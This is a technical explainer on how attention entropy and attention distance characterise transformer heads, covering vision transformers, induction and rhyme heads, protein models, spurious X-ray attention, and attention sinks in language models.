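The score is 1 when the two layers have the same pattern of similarities between pictures, up to scale, and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the first layer of the vision transformer, ranging from the most local to the most global, with the low ResNet layers. The similarity fell steadily as the mean attention distance of the group grew. This is stronger evidence than a distance plot because it compares what the heads produce as well as where they attend. It is still a correlation, since local and global heads may also differ in other ways.

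Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields, which show how much of the image influences a position. They estimated this from how much the vector at the centre would change if each pixel changed slightly. The fields started small and grew gradually in the ResNet, while in the vision transformer they were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network.

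Residual connections, which add the output of a layer's attention to the vector a position already has, complicate the comparison with attention distance. In the later layers, the attention output depended on the whole picture, but the vector after the addition still depended most strongly on the position's own patch. A layer can therefore have only global heads while each patch's vector remains mostly about that patch.

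### Do image models need a large dataset to learn local attention?

Raghu and colleagues found that the amount of training data affected the profile. They compared the models trained on JFT-300M with models trained only on ImageNet, a public dataset of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. With only ImageNet, a Large model (307 million parameters) and a Huge model (632 million) had no local heads in their lowest layers. A smaller Base model (86 million), which also used larger patches, did learn local heads from ImageNet.

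Whether a model learns to attend locally seems to depend partly on whether it has enough training data for its size. The three models fit this explanation, but all of them were trained on labels, and later results with other training methods suggest that other factors matter too.

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared Base models trained in six ways. All six had 12 layers of 12 heads and divided each picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The researchers measured attention distance on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each of 50 classes.

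| Training method | Task during training | Training data | Heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Predict the label | ImageNet-21k (14 million pictures), then ImageNet | Global only |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 400 million pictures with captions | Global only |
| DINO and MoCo | Recognise altered versions of the same picture | ImageNet without labels | Global only |
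| MAE | Reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches | ImageNet without labels | Local and global |
| BEiT | Predict a code for each hidden patch | ImageNet without labels | Local and global |

In all six models, average distance was fairly high in the first layers and fell around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the models trained with labels, captions or altered pictures, but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT. Walmer and colleagues noted that this pattern differs from the simple change from mixed to global heads in Raghu and colleagues' study. The fall in the early-to-middle layers resembles the profile of GPT-2 small, whose distances were shortest in its third to fifth layers, but the two kinds of model differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

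Walmer and colleagues repeated the measurement on a larger collection of 20 models, with model sizes from Small to Huge and patches from 8 to 32 pixels wide. Models trained by the same method had similar profiles. The researchers concluded that the training method determines the order of local and global processing more than model size or patch size does.

The training methods in the table differ in more than the task. CLIP was trained on hundreds of times as many pictures as DINO, so a difference between those two could come from the data. Comparing DINO and MoCo with MAE and BEiT is cleaner, because all four were trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. Even so, DINO and MoCo altered the colours of their training pictures, while MAE only cropped them. The study therefore shows that whole training recipes give different profiles, but doesn't isolate which part of the recipe is responsible.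 The task is a likely cause, since having to reconstruct every hidden patch would favour using local detail through to the last layers.

Walmer and colleagues' study also bears on the question of dataset size. They shifted each patch's attention map to put the query at the centre, then averaged the maps over patches and pictures. The averaged maps revealed heads that attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, such as the one directly above. They called these offset local attention heads and found them in every model they examined, including Large and Huge models trained with MAE on ImageNet pictures alone. Raghu and colleagues had found no local heads in models of these sizes trained with ImageNet labels.

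A large model can learn local attention from about a million pictures if the task encourages it. Reconstructing hidden patches may encourage it more than predicting labels does, because reconstruction gives the model a target for every hidden patch, while a label gives it only one per picture. Walmer and colleagues called offset heads "absolutely necessary" for vision transformers because these models have no built-in way to check how neighbouring features are arranged. But finding these heads in every model does not show that the models need them. Removing the heads and measuring the loss in performance would be a more direct test.

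### A change in training that produced local heads

Santiago Toledo and Martínez showed in 2026 that even a model that learns from labels can develop local attention with little data. They trained a very small vision transformer, with 8 layers of 8 heads and 2.4 million parameters, on three datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, setting aside a fifth of them for validation. Their baseline training altered the pictures only by cropping and flipping them. The modern version added three techniques:

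- AutoAugment applies a set of changes to the shape and colour of each picture. (For one dataset, they used simpler colour changes instead.)
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area.
- Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of the correct label.

They then measured every head's normalised entropy and its attention distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. They tried all eight combinations of the techniques on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. The table gives the lowest distance and the lowest entropy of any head in each model.

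| Techniques added | Lowest distance | Lowest normalised entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.551 | 48.5% |
| Label smoothing | 0.315 | 0.635 | 49.2% |
| AutoAugment | 0.254 | 0.763 | 55.2% |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 0.210 | 0.644 | 55.6% |
| CutMix | 0.021 | 0.096 | 55.1% |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 0.024 | 0.106 | 55.1% |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 0.009 | 0.054 | 60.3% |
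| All three | 0.008 | 0.047 | 63.4% |

The four models trained with CutMix each had at least one head with an attention distance of 0.024 or less, while no head in the other four models had a distance below 0.210. A head that attends uniformly over the same 8 by 8 grid has a distance of 0.42. Santiago Toledo and Martínez concluded that CutMix caused the local attention in this experiment. The gap is large enough to make that convincing for CIFAR-100, although they trained each model only once.

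The effect was much weaker on the other two datasets, where they compared only the baseline and modern versions. The lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet. Both modern versions included CutMix, but the Tiny-ImageNet value is higher than the 0.210 that the CIFAR-100 model reached without CutMix, so CutMix evidently doesn't always produce very local heads.

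The most extreme average distance, 0.008, is about 0.08 patches, because the diagonal of the grid is 9.9 patches long. Every other patch is at least one patch away from the query's own, so the head must give more than 90% of its attention to that patch, which makes it almost a pure self head. Its entropy is consistent with this, since 0.047 of the maximum is 0.2 nats, or an effective support of 1.2 patches.

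Santiago Toledo and Martínez compared the local heads with the early layers of a convolutional network. But unlike a convolution, the most local head moves hardly any information between patches. The comparison may suit other first-layer heads better, since all of them had fairly short distances in the modern CIFAR-100 model.

The researchers attribute the effect to CutMix forcing the model to recognise objects from parts of a picture, so that the early layers learn to use local detail. Another possibility is that the model learns not to mix information across the edge of a pasted rectangle, because the other side belongs to a different picture. Attending to nearby patches, or only to the query's own patch, would reduce that mixing. The experiment did not separate these explanations. Covering the rectangle with a plain colour could do so, because that hides part of the picture without adding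 anything from another one.

### Does "global" mean more than "close to uniform"?

In most of the vision plots, a "global" head may be attending evenly to all patches, or to a few patches whose positions are unrelated to the query's. Neither Dosovitskiy and colleagues nor Raghu and colleagues compared their distances with a uniform baseline, which is about 116 pixels for their 224-pixel images with 16-pixel patches. A distance that levels off near that value fits either pattern. The table shows how several idealised heads would score on a 14 by 14 grid of patches.

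| Every query attends to | Mean distance in patches | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| One patch near the centre | 5.4 | 0 |
| All patches equally | 7.3 | 5.28 |
| One patch, in a random place in each picture | 7.3 | 0 |
| One fixed corner | 10.1 | 0 |
| The corner farthest from the query | 14.3 | 0 |

The second and third heads have the same distance, even though one spreads its attention over 196 patches and the other attends to a single patch. The last row shows the highest possible score, which is about twice the uniform baseline, so heads that favour distant patches can score well above that baseline.

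Some real heads resemble the third row. Walmer and colleagues found that attention in the middle and late layers of the fully supervised and CLIP models concentrated on a few seemingly arbitrary patches. Many heads across these layers attended to the same patches, but the patches changed from picture to picture. If the patches are spread fairly evenly over the grid, such heads will have an average distance near the uniform baseline but much lower entropy. On a plot of distance alone, they would look like heads that spread their attention over the whole picture.

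In DINO and MoCo, by contrast, the late heads tended to focus on the main object, which photographers usually place near the centre. If all queries attend to the centre, the attention distance falls below the uniform baseline, towards the 5.4 patches in the first row. A slightly lower plateau could therefore mean that the heads are focusing on the object rather than becoming more local in any useful sense.

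The figures from Santiago Toledo and Martínez include one clear case of a head attending farther away than uniform attention would. In their baseline model for CIFAR-100, the head with the longest reach had a distance of 0.588, compared with 0.42 for a uniform head. Even if every query attended to the same corner, the distance on their 8 by 8 grid would be only 0.55. A distance of 0.588 therefore requires different queries to attend to different places and favour patches far from their own. This head was in the least accurate of the eight models, so long-distance attention is not necessarily a sign of better processing.

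Entropy would resolve much of the uncertainty about "global" heads, because it distinguishes heads that attend evenly across patches from heads that attend to only a few. Santiago Toledo and Martínez plotted both measures for each head. In their baseline CIFAR-100 model, every head had a distance above 0.31 and a normalised entropy of at least 0.55. They described these heads as global and diffuse, although an entropy of 0.55 corresponds to an effective support of only about 10 of the 64 patches.

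### Does local attention make a model more accurate?

Raghu and colleagues suggested that using local information in the early layers is important for strong performance. When they trained the Large and Huge models on ImageNet alone, the local heads were missing and accuracy was much worse. The Base model kept its local heads, and they reported that it performed similarly with either dataset.

The accuracies that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had published for these types of model make the pattern less tidy. They first trained each model on one of the datasets and then trained it further on ImageNet, with these results:

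| Model | Accuracy after ImageNet only | Accuracy after JFT-300M | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 73.4% | 80.7% | 7.3 points |
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 76.5% | 87.1% | 10.6 points |

The Base model gained less than the Large one, as Raghu and colleagues' argument requires, but its 7-point gain is too large for its two results to count as similar. With ImageNet alone, the Large model did better than the Base model even though only the Base model had local heads. The Large model's smaller patches probably helped, so we can learn little about the effect of local attention alone by comparing the two models.

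The CIFAR-100 experiment is a better comparison because the architecture and data stayed the same. CutMix alone raised accuracy by 6.6 points and produced very local heads. AutoAugment alone raised it by 6.7 points, but the most local head in that model still had a distance of 0.254. Santiago Toledo and Martínez concluded that the two techniques improve accuracy in different ways. The results show at least that a model can become much more accurate without strongly local heads. CutMix may still help because of the local heads it produces, or the heads may be a side effect. Researchers could test this by training with CutMix while preventing the early layers from attending locally, then measuring how much of the 6.6-point gain remains.

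## Which kinds of head can the two numbers tell apart?

Attention entropy and attention distance together can distinguish a previous-token head from a first-token head or a uniform one. They can't distinguish a head that attends to keys based on position from one that attends based on content if both attend equally far away. An average can also hide the fact that a head does several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually add other scores when they want to sort heads into kinds.

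### What each number ignores

Entropy doesn't depend on which keys hold the weights, so self, previous-token, first-token and induction heads can all have an entropy near zero. Distance separates them, as these values for a 1,024-token text show. The induction head's row covers only queries in the second copy of a passage that repeats after 200 tokens.

| Head | Mean distance in tokens | Mean entropy in nats |
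|---|---|---|
| Self head | 0 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 0 |
| Induction head | 199 | 0 |
| First-token head | 512 | 0 |
| Uniform head | 256 | 5.94 |

Heads with the same attention distance can distribute their attention differently within a row. A head that attends only to the token 4 back has a distance of 4 and an entropy of 0 nats. A head that splits its attention evenly between its own position and the token 8 back also has a distance of 4, but its entropy is 0.69 nats. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all nine positions from 0 to 8 back has the same distance and an entropy of 2.20 nats.

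The two measures aren't fully independent, because a head can't spread its attention widely without reaching some distant tokens. For a given mean distance D in a text with a causal mask, the row with the highest entropy is one whose weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back. Its entropy is

H = (1 + D) ln(1 + D) − D ln D

which comes to 1.39 nats for a distance of 1 and 2.50 nats for a distance of 4. A head with a mean distance of one token therefore can't have an effective support of more than 4 tokens. The limit also holds for averages over many rows. High entropy thus rules out a very short distance, but a head with low entropy can attend at any distance.

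### Position or content?

Suppose one head always attends only to the token 4 back. Another attends only to a matching word, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 7 tokens back. Both have a mean distance of 4 and an entropy of zero, although only the second head's attention depends on the text.

Vig and Belinkov introduced a third measure, attention variability, for this purpose. It compares each attention weight with the average weight for the same pair of positions over all sentences:

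V = Σ |aᵢⱼ(x) − āᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ aᵢⱼ(x))

Here aᵢⱼ(x) is the weight that position i gives to position j in sentence x, and āᵢⱼ is its average over sentences. Both sums run over all sentences and all pairs of positions. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for a head with the same attention pattern in every sentence.

The head that always attends 4 back has a variability of zero. The matching head's average weight is 1/7 on each of the seven positions. In any one sentence, the weight on the attended key differs from its average by 6/7 and the weights on the other six keys differ by 1/7 each, for a total of 12/7. Dividing by 2 gives a variability of 6/7, or about 0.86. More generally, a head that attends to one key at a time, and to each of m keys equally often, has a variability of 1 − 1/m.

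| Head | Distance | Entropy | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 back | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching word, 1 to 7 back | 4 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Even spread over 0 to 8 back | 4 | 2.20 | 0 |

Variability can't replace the other two measures, since self, previous-token and uniform heads all score zero. A high score also doesn't show what content a head responds to. A head that attends to the last comma and one that attends to the last name could both score highly.

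In GPT-2 small, many heads in the first layers had low variability. Vig and Belinkov suggested that this could explain why attention in those layers rarely followed grammatical links. They gave two heads from layer 0 as examples. One attended mainly to the current token, and only 4% of its attention connected grammatically linked words. The other spread its attention roughly evenly, and its figure was only 10%.

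The researchers calculated variability from only the first ten tokens of each sentence, to have enough data for every position. This is adequate for heads that follow a fixed pattern, but the keys can be at most nine tokens back, so a head that responds to content farther away may have little chance to do so.

### The head with the longest reach in GPT-2 small

Head 1 in layer 5 has a mean distance of 14.2 tokens, and the sample of ten tokens would miss most of its behaviour. Vig and Belinkov found that it attended to single words in repeated phrases, and the repeats were often far apart. Its entropy was 0.41, an effective support of about 1.5 tokens.

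Entropy and distance together describe this head well as focused and long-range. They rule out a uniform head, which would have a much higher entropy, and a previous-token head, which would have a distance of 1. A first-token head isn't a candidate either, because the study left out attention to the first token. This also means the two numbers mainly describe the head when it attended to something else, probably a repeat.

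Entropy and mean distance can't distinguish an induction head from a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token. If a phrase recurs after 15 tokens, the induction head attends 14 tokens back, to the token that followed the earlier copy, while the other head attends 15 tokens back, to the copy itself. Both have zero entropy, and the one-token difference in mean distance would go unnoticed because the gap between repeats varies. Describing a head as attending to "words in repeated phrases" doesn't distinguish the two either.

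An induction score does separate them, because it counts only attention to the token after an earlier match, but it can be too narrow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting attention heads, made by the AI company Anthropic, and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied exact tokens, while those in middle layers could match more loosely.

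One of these looser heads responded to rhyme. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attended to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared earlier. The head matched the vowel sound at the end of the line, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. An induction score based on identical tokens doesn't count this match. Entropy and distance include it but can't distinguish it from other focused attention at the same distance.

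### Distance and direction in images

Attention distance in images also leaves out direction. A head that attends to the patch directly above the query and one that attends to the patch on its left both have a distance of one patch and an entropy of zero. The difference appears in the attention offset, the displacement from query to key with its direction included. The mean offset of a row can be written as

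o = Σⱼ pⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

The mean offset is calculated like attention distance, but without turning each displacement into a length. On a grid, it is a pair of numbers, one for each axis. Walmer and colleagues' offset heads, which attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, have a clearly nonzero mean offset. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the eight neighbouring patches has a mean offset of zero, because opposite directions cancel, but an attention distance of 1.21 patches.

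The same cancellation can happen between rows. A head that attends to the left neighbour for half its queries and the right neighbour for the other half has an average offset of zero, even though each row has a direction. A researcher therefore needs the spread of the offsets as well as their mean. In a language model with a causal mask, all keys lie at or before the query, so the mean offset is the distance with a minus sign.

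Direction matters more when the tokens are small. In a model that treats single pixels as tokens, a head that attends from each pixel to the one on its right could help detect vertical edges, and a head that attends to the pixel below could help detect horizontal edges, but both heads have the same distance and entropy. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of this kind in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*. The models were given no information about which pixels were neighbours and had to learn this from the pictures.

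Models that treated each pixel as a token were more accurate than models of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels. On CIFAR-100, the Small version reached 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with patches. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the pixel model processed four times as many tokens. But the result shows that a transformer can learn to use spatial structure that nobody built into it.

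Changing the token size also changes which pixel comparisons count toward attention distance. In a model with patches, the first layer merges the pixels of each patch before any attention, so comparing two pixels in the same patch needs no attention and adds nothing to the distance. In a pixel model, a head has to attend to another token to make the same comparison. Two models could therefore combine the same pixels early on and still have different distance profiles, even with all distances measured in pixels.

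### One head, several behaviours

A mean entropy can hide a mixture of focused and broad rows, as with the head that alternated between 2 keys and 200. Suppose a head with 64 keys attends to one key on half its inputs and evenly to all 64 on the rest. Its mean entropy is the same as that of a head that always attends evenly to 8 keys. The mean distances can also be equal, depending on which 8 keys the second head attends to.

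The spread of the row entropies would reveal such a mixture, but some mixed heads have a low entropy in all their behaviours. Luger and colleagues describe one in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified it as a head that helps the model to keep track of the width of a line of text. When they looked at its attention over a broad range of text, they found three behaviours:

- In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first.
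- In a long word such as "interpretability", which the tokenizer splits into "interpret" and "ability", it also attends from the second part to the first.
- At a line break, it attends to an earlier line break. This is the behaviour already known from the earlier work.

If the head attends almost entirely to one token each time, the entropy is near zero for all three behaviours, so a histogram of row entropies would show one group. A histogram of distances would show two, because in these examples the head attends one token back for years and split words, while line breaks are usually farther apart. If lines are 16 tokens long and the three behaviours are equally common, the mean distance is 6 tokens, even though none of the behaviours involves attending 6 tokens back.

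Luger and colleagues separated the three behaviours by looking at the vectors inside the head. They collected the query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest outputs, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Years, split words and line breaks formed distinct clusters in all three sets of vectors. They treat such clusters as a hint rather than proof, and propose a stronger test for future work, which would split the head into three new heads and check that together they reproduce its output.

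The attention patterns didn't fully define the behaviours the researchers had identified. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, so the researchers expected the head to respond to all of these years. When they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head, in a middle layer, attended to tokens that were themselves misleading. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. The distance of that attention depends on where the foreign city appears in the list, so a mean distance would partly reflect how the researchers had ordered the cities.

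On ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Entropy and distance would show only that the head's attention was focused on a token some way back. The full row of attention weights would also show that the token was "a", but not why the head attended to it.

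Entropy and distance can still help narrow the search for interesting heads. HeadVis opens with a scatter plot of all heads, in which the user can choose a measure for each axis, and Luger and colleagues report that heads at the extremes are often the interpretable ones. Researchers then need to do further work to decide what kind of head they have found.

### Sorting heads in protein models

Entropy has been more successful as one score among several. *Induction Meets Biology* studies how protein models recognise repeated segments. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models treat each amino acid as a token and learn to fill in missing ones. The researchers found that 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 consistently mattered for completing a repeat. They scored each of these heads on nine properties, including normalised entropy, and used a clustering algorithm to group heads with similar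 scores.

Three groups of heads emerged. Relative-position heads attend a fixed number of places forward or back. Induction heads attend from one copy of a repeat to the matching place in the other. These models have no causal mask, so an induction head can attend to the matching amino acid itself. Amino-acid-biased heads attend more to certain amino acids. The table gives the average scores for each group.

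| Group | Heads | Normalised entropy | Induction score | Relative-position score | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-position | 99 | 0.324 | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.080 |
| Induction | 7 | 0.537 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.761 |
| Amino-acid-biased | 43 | 0.765 | 0.045 | 0.817 | 0.283 |

In a protein of 200 amino acids, these entropies correspond to effective supports of about 6, 17 and 58 tokens. The groups had the same order in a second model, ESM-C, with normalised entropies of 0.306, 0.503 and 0.706. The groups clearly differ in average entropy, but entropy was one of the nine scores used to form them, so the clustering itself produces some of the difference. A fairer test would be to group the heads by the other eight scores and then compare their entropies.

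Average entropy alone would be a poor way to find the induction heads, which lie between the other two groups. Their induction score identifies them much more clearly. Their entropy is far above the near-zero value of an ideal induction head, probably because the average includes queries outside the repeats, where such a head has nothing to match. For the induction heads, the largest weight in each row was typically about 2.7 times as large for queries inside the repeats as for those outside.

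The relative-position score uses signed offset instead of distance. For each query, the researchers took the offset to the key with the most attention and divided it by the length of the protein. They calculated the standard deviation of this value across the queries in each protein, averaged it over proteins and subtracted the average from 1. A head that always attends 4 places back therefore scores 1, ignoring the first four queries, which have no key 4 places back.

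Dividing by the length makes the score less useful for heads that attend nearby. The head described earlier, whose match is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 7 places back, has a standard deviation of 2 places. In a protein of 200 amino acids, this gives a score of 0.99, about the same as the average for the relative-position group. So a head that chooses its keys by content can get an almost perfect score.

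Context sensitivity solves this problem by measuring how much a head's attention rows change when one copy of the repeat is altered. It is low for heads that follow position alone. The measure was included partly because some amino-acid-biased heads attend locally and score highly on relative position.

Choosing the number of groups also involved some judgement. Two standard tests both supported three groups for ESM-3, but one of them supported two for ESM-C. The researchers chose three for ESM-C because using two tended to merge the relative-position heads with the amino-acid-biased ones. The classification covers only heads that matter for repeats, so the other 1,003 heads in ESM-3 may include kinds that don't fit any of the groups.

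### A head that attends to labels on X-rays

In at least one study of image models, entropy and distance together picked out an unusual head. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) took a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, ran it on 200 chest X-rays, and measured how each of its 144 heads spread the classification token's attention over the 196 image patches. Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of an X-ray, and a model that relies on this text may fail at a hospital with different labels.

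Three heads had an entropy below 3 nats:

| Head | Entropy in nats | Distance in patches | Largest weight on one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 2 | 2.97 | 2.00 | 0.094 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | 2.91 | 2.28 | 0.090 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | 2.88 | 6.18 | 0.346 |

The three heads have similar entropy, but the head in layer 8 has a much greater distance and a far larger peak. The classification token has no position in the image, so its attention distance has to be measured from some other point. Muhumuza and Kalenzi interpret a high value as attention far from the centre. A uniform head would score about 5.4 patches from the centre, so a score of 6.18 is unusual only for a head with low entropy.

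The largest weight adds information that entropy doesn't capture. A row with a weight of 0.346 on one patch and the rest spread evenly over about 30 patches has an entropy of 2.88 nats, nearly the same as an even spread over 18 patches, which has no peak. Rényi entropy of order 2 would separate the two, with effective supports of about 7 and 18 patches.

On the first X-ray the researchers examined, the head's attention peaked on text in the top-left corner. After finding the head, they sorted the images by the ratio of average attention per patch in that corner to the average in the centre, where the lungs are. In 123 of the 200 X-rays, the corner received more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. In the rest, it usually did not receive more than the centre, so the head doesn't simply attend to a fixed place. The corners in the 123 X-rays also had more local contrast, which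 text tends to produce.

The peak of 0.346 is larger than the typical effect. Across the 123 images, the nine corner patches received an average weight of 0.0164 each. Together they received about 15% of the attention, roughly three times what a uniform head would give them.

To test whether the text caused the behaviour, Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled the corner with texture resembling its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the 123 images with high corner attention and hardly changed in the others. Some of that rise could be a selection effect, since they chose those 123 images partly for their low attention to the lungs. Filling in a different part of the picture would be a useful control. Still, the experiment gives more direct evidence of what the head responds to than any summary of its attention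 could.

The same procedure found comparable heads in two other vision transformers, where 80% and 88% of the X-rays met the criterion. Searching for heads that are focused but attend far from the centre seems to be a practical first step for finding such behaviour. It would work less well for labels near the middle of a picture, because the attention distance would then look normal.

### Describing tokens instead of heads

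Li and colleagues used attention entropy to compare tokens in Qwen3 language models during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to maths problems and gets a reward for correct ones. They averaged over heads first, so their results don't describe single heads.

Entropy tracked the number of supporting positions well. The researchers counted how many positions it took to collect a given share of a token's attention. This count was consistently lower for the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each response than for the 20% with the highest. The result held for normalised entropy, raw entropy, raw entropy over the first 512 tokens of the response, and entropy over the 256 largest weights. Some agreement is inevitable, because entropy and the number of positions both measure the spread of attention.

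Entropy's relationship with distance was much less stable. Low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back when the researchers used normalised entropy, but high-entropy tokens attended much farther back when they used raw entropy, partly because tokens late in a response have more keys and so tend to have higher raw entropy. The gap shrank when the researchers used only the first 512 tokens, and it was also small for the 256 largest weights. Li and colleagues concluded that attention entropy should not serve as a measure of local or long-range attention.

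Attention entropy also differs from the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is the entropy of its predicted probabilities over the vocabulary. Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between the two was −0.19, so a linear relationship would account for only about 4% of the variance. The model was often uncertain when predicting words such as "Maybe" and "Wait", but its attention was concentrated. Words such as "divide" and "minus" were often easy to predict, even with attention spread over many positions.

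A Qwen3 model trained on all tokens averaged 34.4% on four sets of maths problems. Training on only the low-entropy 20% of tokens was stable but gave 31.7%, while training on a random 20% gave 33.7%. Training on only the high-entropy 20% collapsed in five of eight runs, and the average over all eight was 22.1%.

Li and colleagues then kept all tokens but gave more weight to low-entropy tokens early in training and to high-entropy tokens later. This raised the average to between 37.2% and 37.4%, depending on the layer that supplied the entropy. Reversing the order gave 36.9%, so the order may not matter much for the average, although it did matter for the hardest set of problems. Attention entropy therefore seems to capture a difference between tokens that affects training. Because the researchers merged the heads first, we can't tell from these results which heads, or kinds of head, produce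 that difference.

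## How do attention sinks distort both numbers?

An attention sink can make a head look focused when it spreads the rest of its attention over the whole text, or long-range when it otherwise attends only to the previous token. A sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. In language models, it is usually the first token of the text. Attention to a sink often has little effect on a head's output, but it counts toward entropy and distance like any other attention.

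### Why so much attention goes to the first token

The softmax makes the attention weights in each row sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. But its output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it can come close by putting most of its weight on a key whose value vector is near zero. If that key gets 90% of the weight, the output shrinks to about a tenth of what the other keys would produce on their own.

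In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in Llama 3 8B had much shorter key and value vectors than the other tokens. A short key would normally lead to low attention scores, but this one pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so its scores were high.

Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this standard, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B were sink heads on ordinary text and 91% were sink heads on random tokens, so sinks depend little on the meaning of the text.

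They then trained small language models of about 60 million parameters and gave each head an extra learned key, with its value vector fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero. Instead, 73% of heads gave more than 30% of their attention to the extra key, and the model predicted text just as well. When the researchers gave the extra key a large fixed value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. Sinks evidently form on keys that a head can attend to with little effect on its output.

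Another experiment replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately, so a row need not sum to one. Sinks almost disappeared, remaining in only 0.4% of heads. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought sinks back in 30% of heads. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share of sink heads from 45% to 2.5%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). The requirement that weights sum to one therefore seems to be at least part of the cause of sinks.

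### Active and dormant heads

A sink allows a head to work on some inputs and do almost nothing on others. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes such a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head normally attends to the marker that starts every text, but when the previous token is an apostrophe, it attends sharply to the apostrophe instead. The start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head changes a token's vector considerably after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

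Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call the two states active and dormant. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code. When they set the head's output to zero, the model became much worse at predicting code, but its predictions for Wikipedia hardly changed. A researcher who profiled this head only on Wikipedia would mostly be measuring its sink.

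Guo and colleagues also studied how sinks develop by training a very small transformer on an artificial task. In most positions the next character depended only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The feed-forward network learned the ordinary predictions, and the single attention head learned to copy. At non-trigger characters, where copying would have made the predictions worse, the head attended to the start marker.

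For a simplified version of this model, they proved that two changes reinforce each other during training. A small value vector makes the start marker harmless to attend to, so the marker's score rises. As the marker receives more attention, training shrinks its value vector further. Replacing the softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero stopped both changes. The researchers also found rising scores and shrinking value vectors together in training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a much larger language model, although they tracked these on a single short prompt.

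### Does the sink help the model?

Barbero and colleagues argue that attending to a sink slows the mixing of tokens, which stops a deep model from mixing them too much. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and many rounds of averaging can make their vectors too similar to tell apart.

As part of their evidence, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B (for example, "greatest" to "best") and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways. In small models they trained with the marker always first, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, some of the extra spread could come from that damage.

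The training experiments avoid this problem. They used models of about 120 million parameters, trained on texts of different lengths but with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the texts got longer. The over-mixing account predicts this, because a longer text has more tokens to mix.

It also predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also state that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to the first token in a typical prompt. That figure is a share of attention, not of heads. The 78% of heads would together give the first token more than 62% of all attention, so a figure near 80%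 is plausible, but the head count doesn't establish it.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the sink forms at the first position. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every other token gets an average of several vectors, which partly cancel, so its output tends to be shorter. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers can detect and amplify this difference.

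Peng and colleagues tested how much the sink depends on the start marker by removing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of sink heads fell from 94% to 89%, with the entire loss in the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with sliding windows, where most tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first one, so the model learned to recognise the marker instead of the position.

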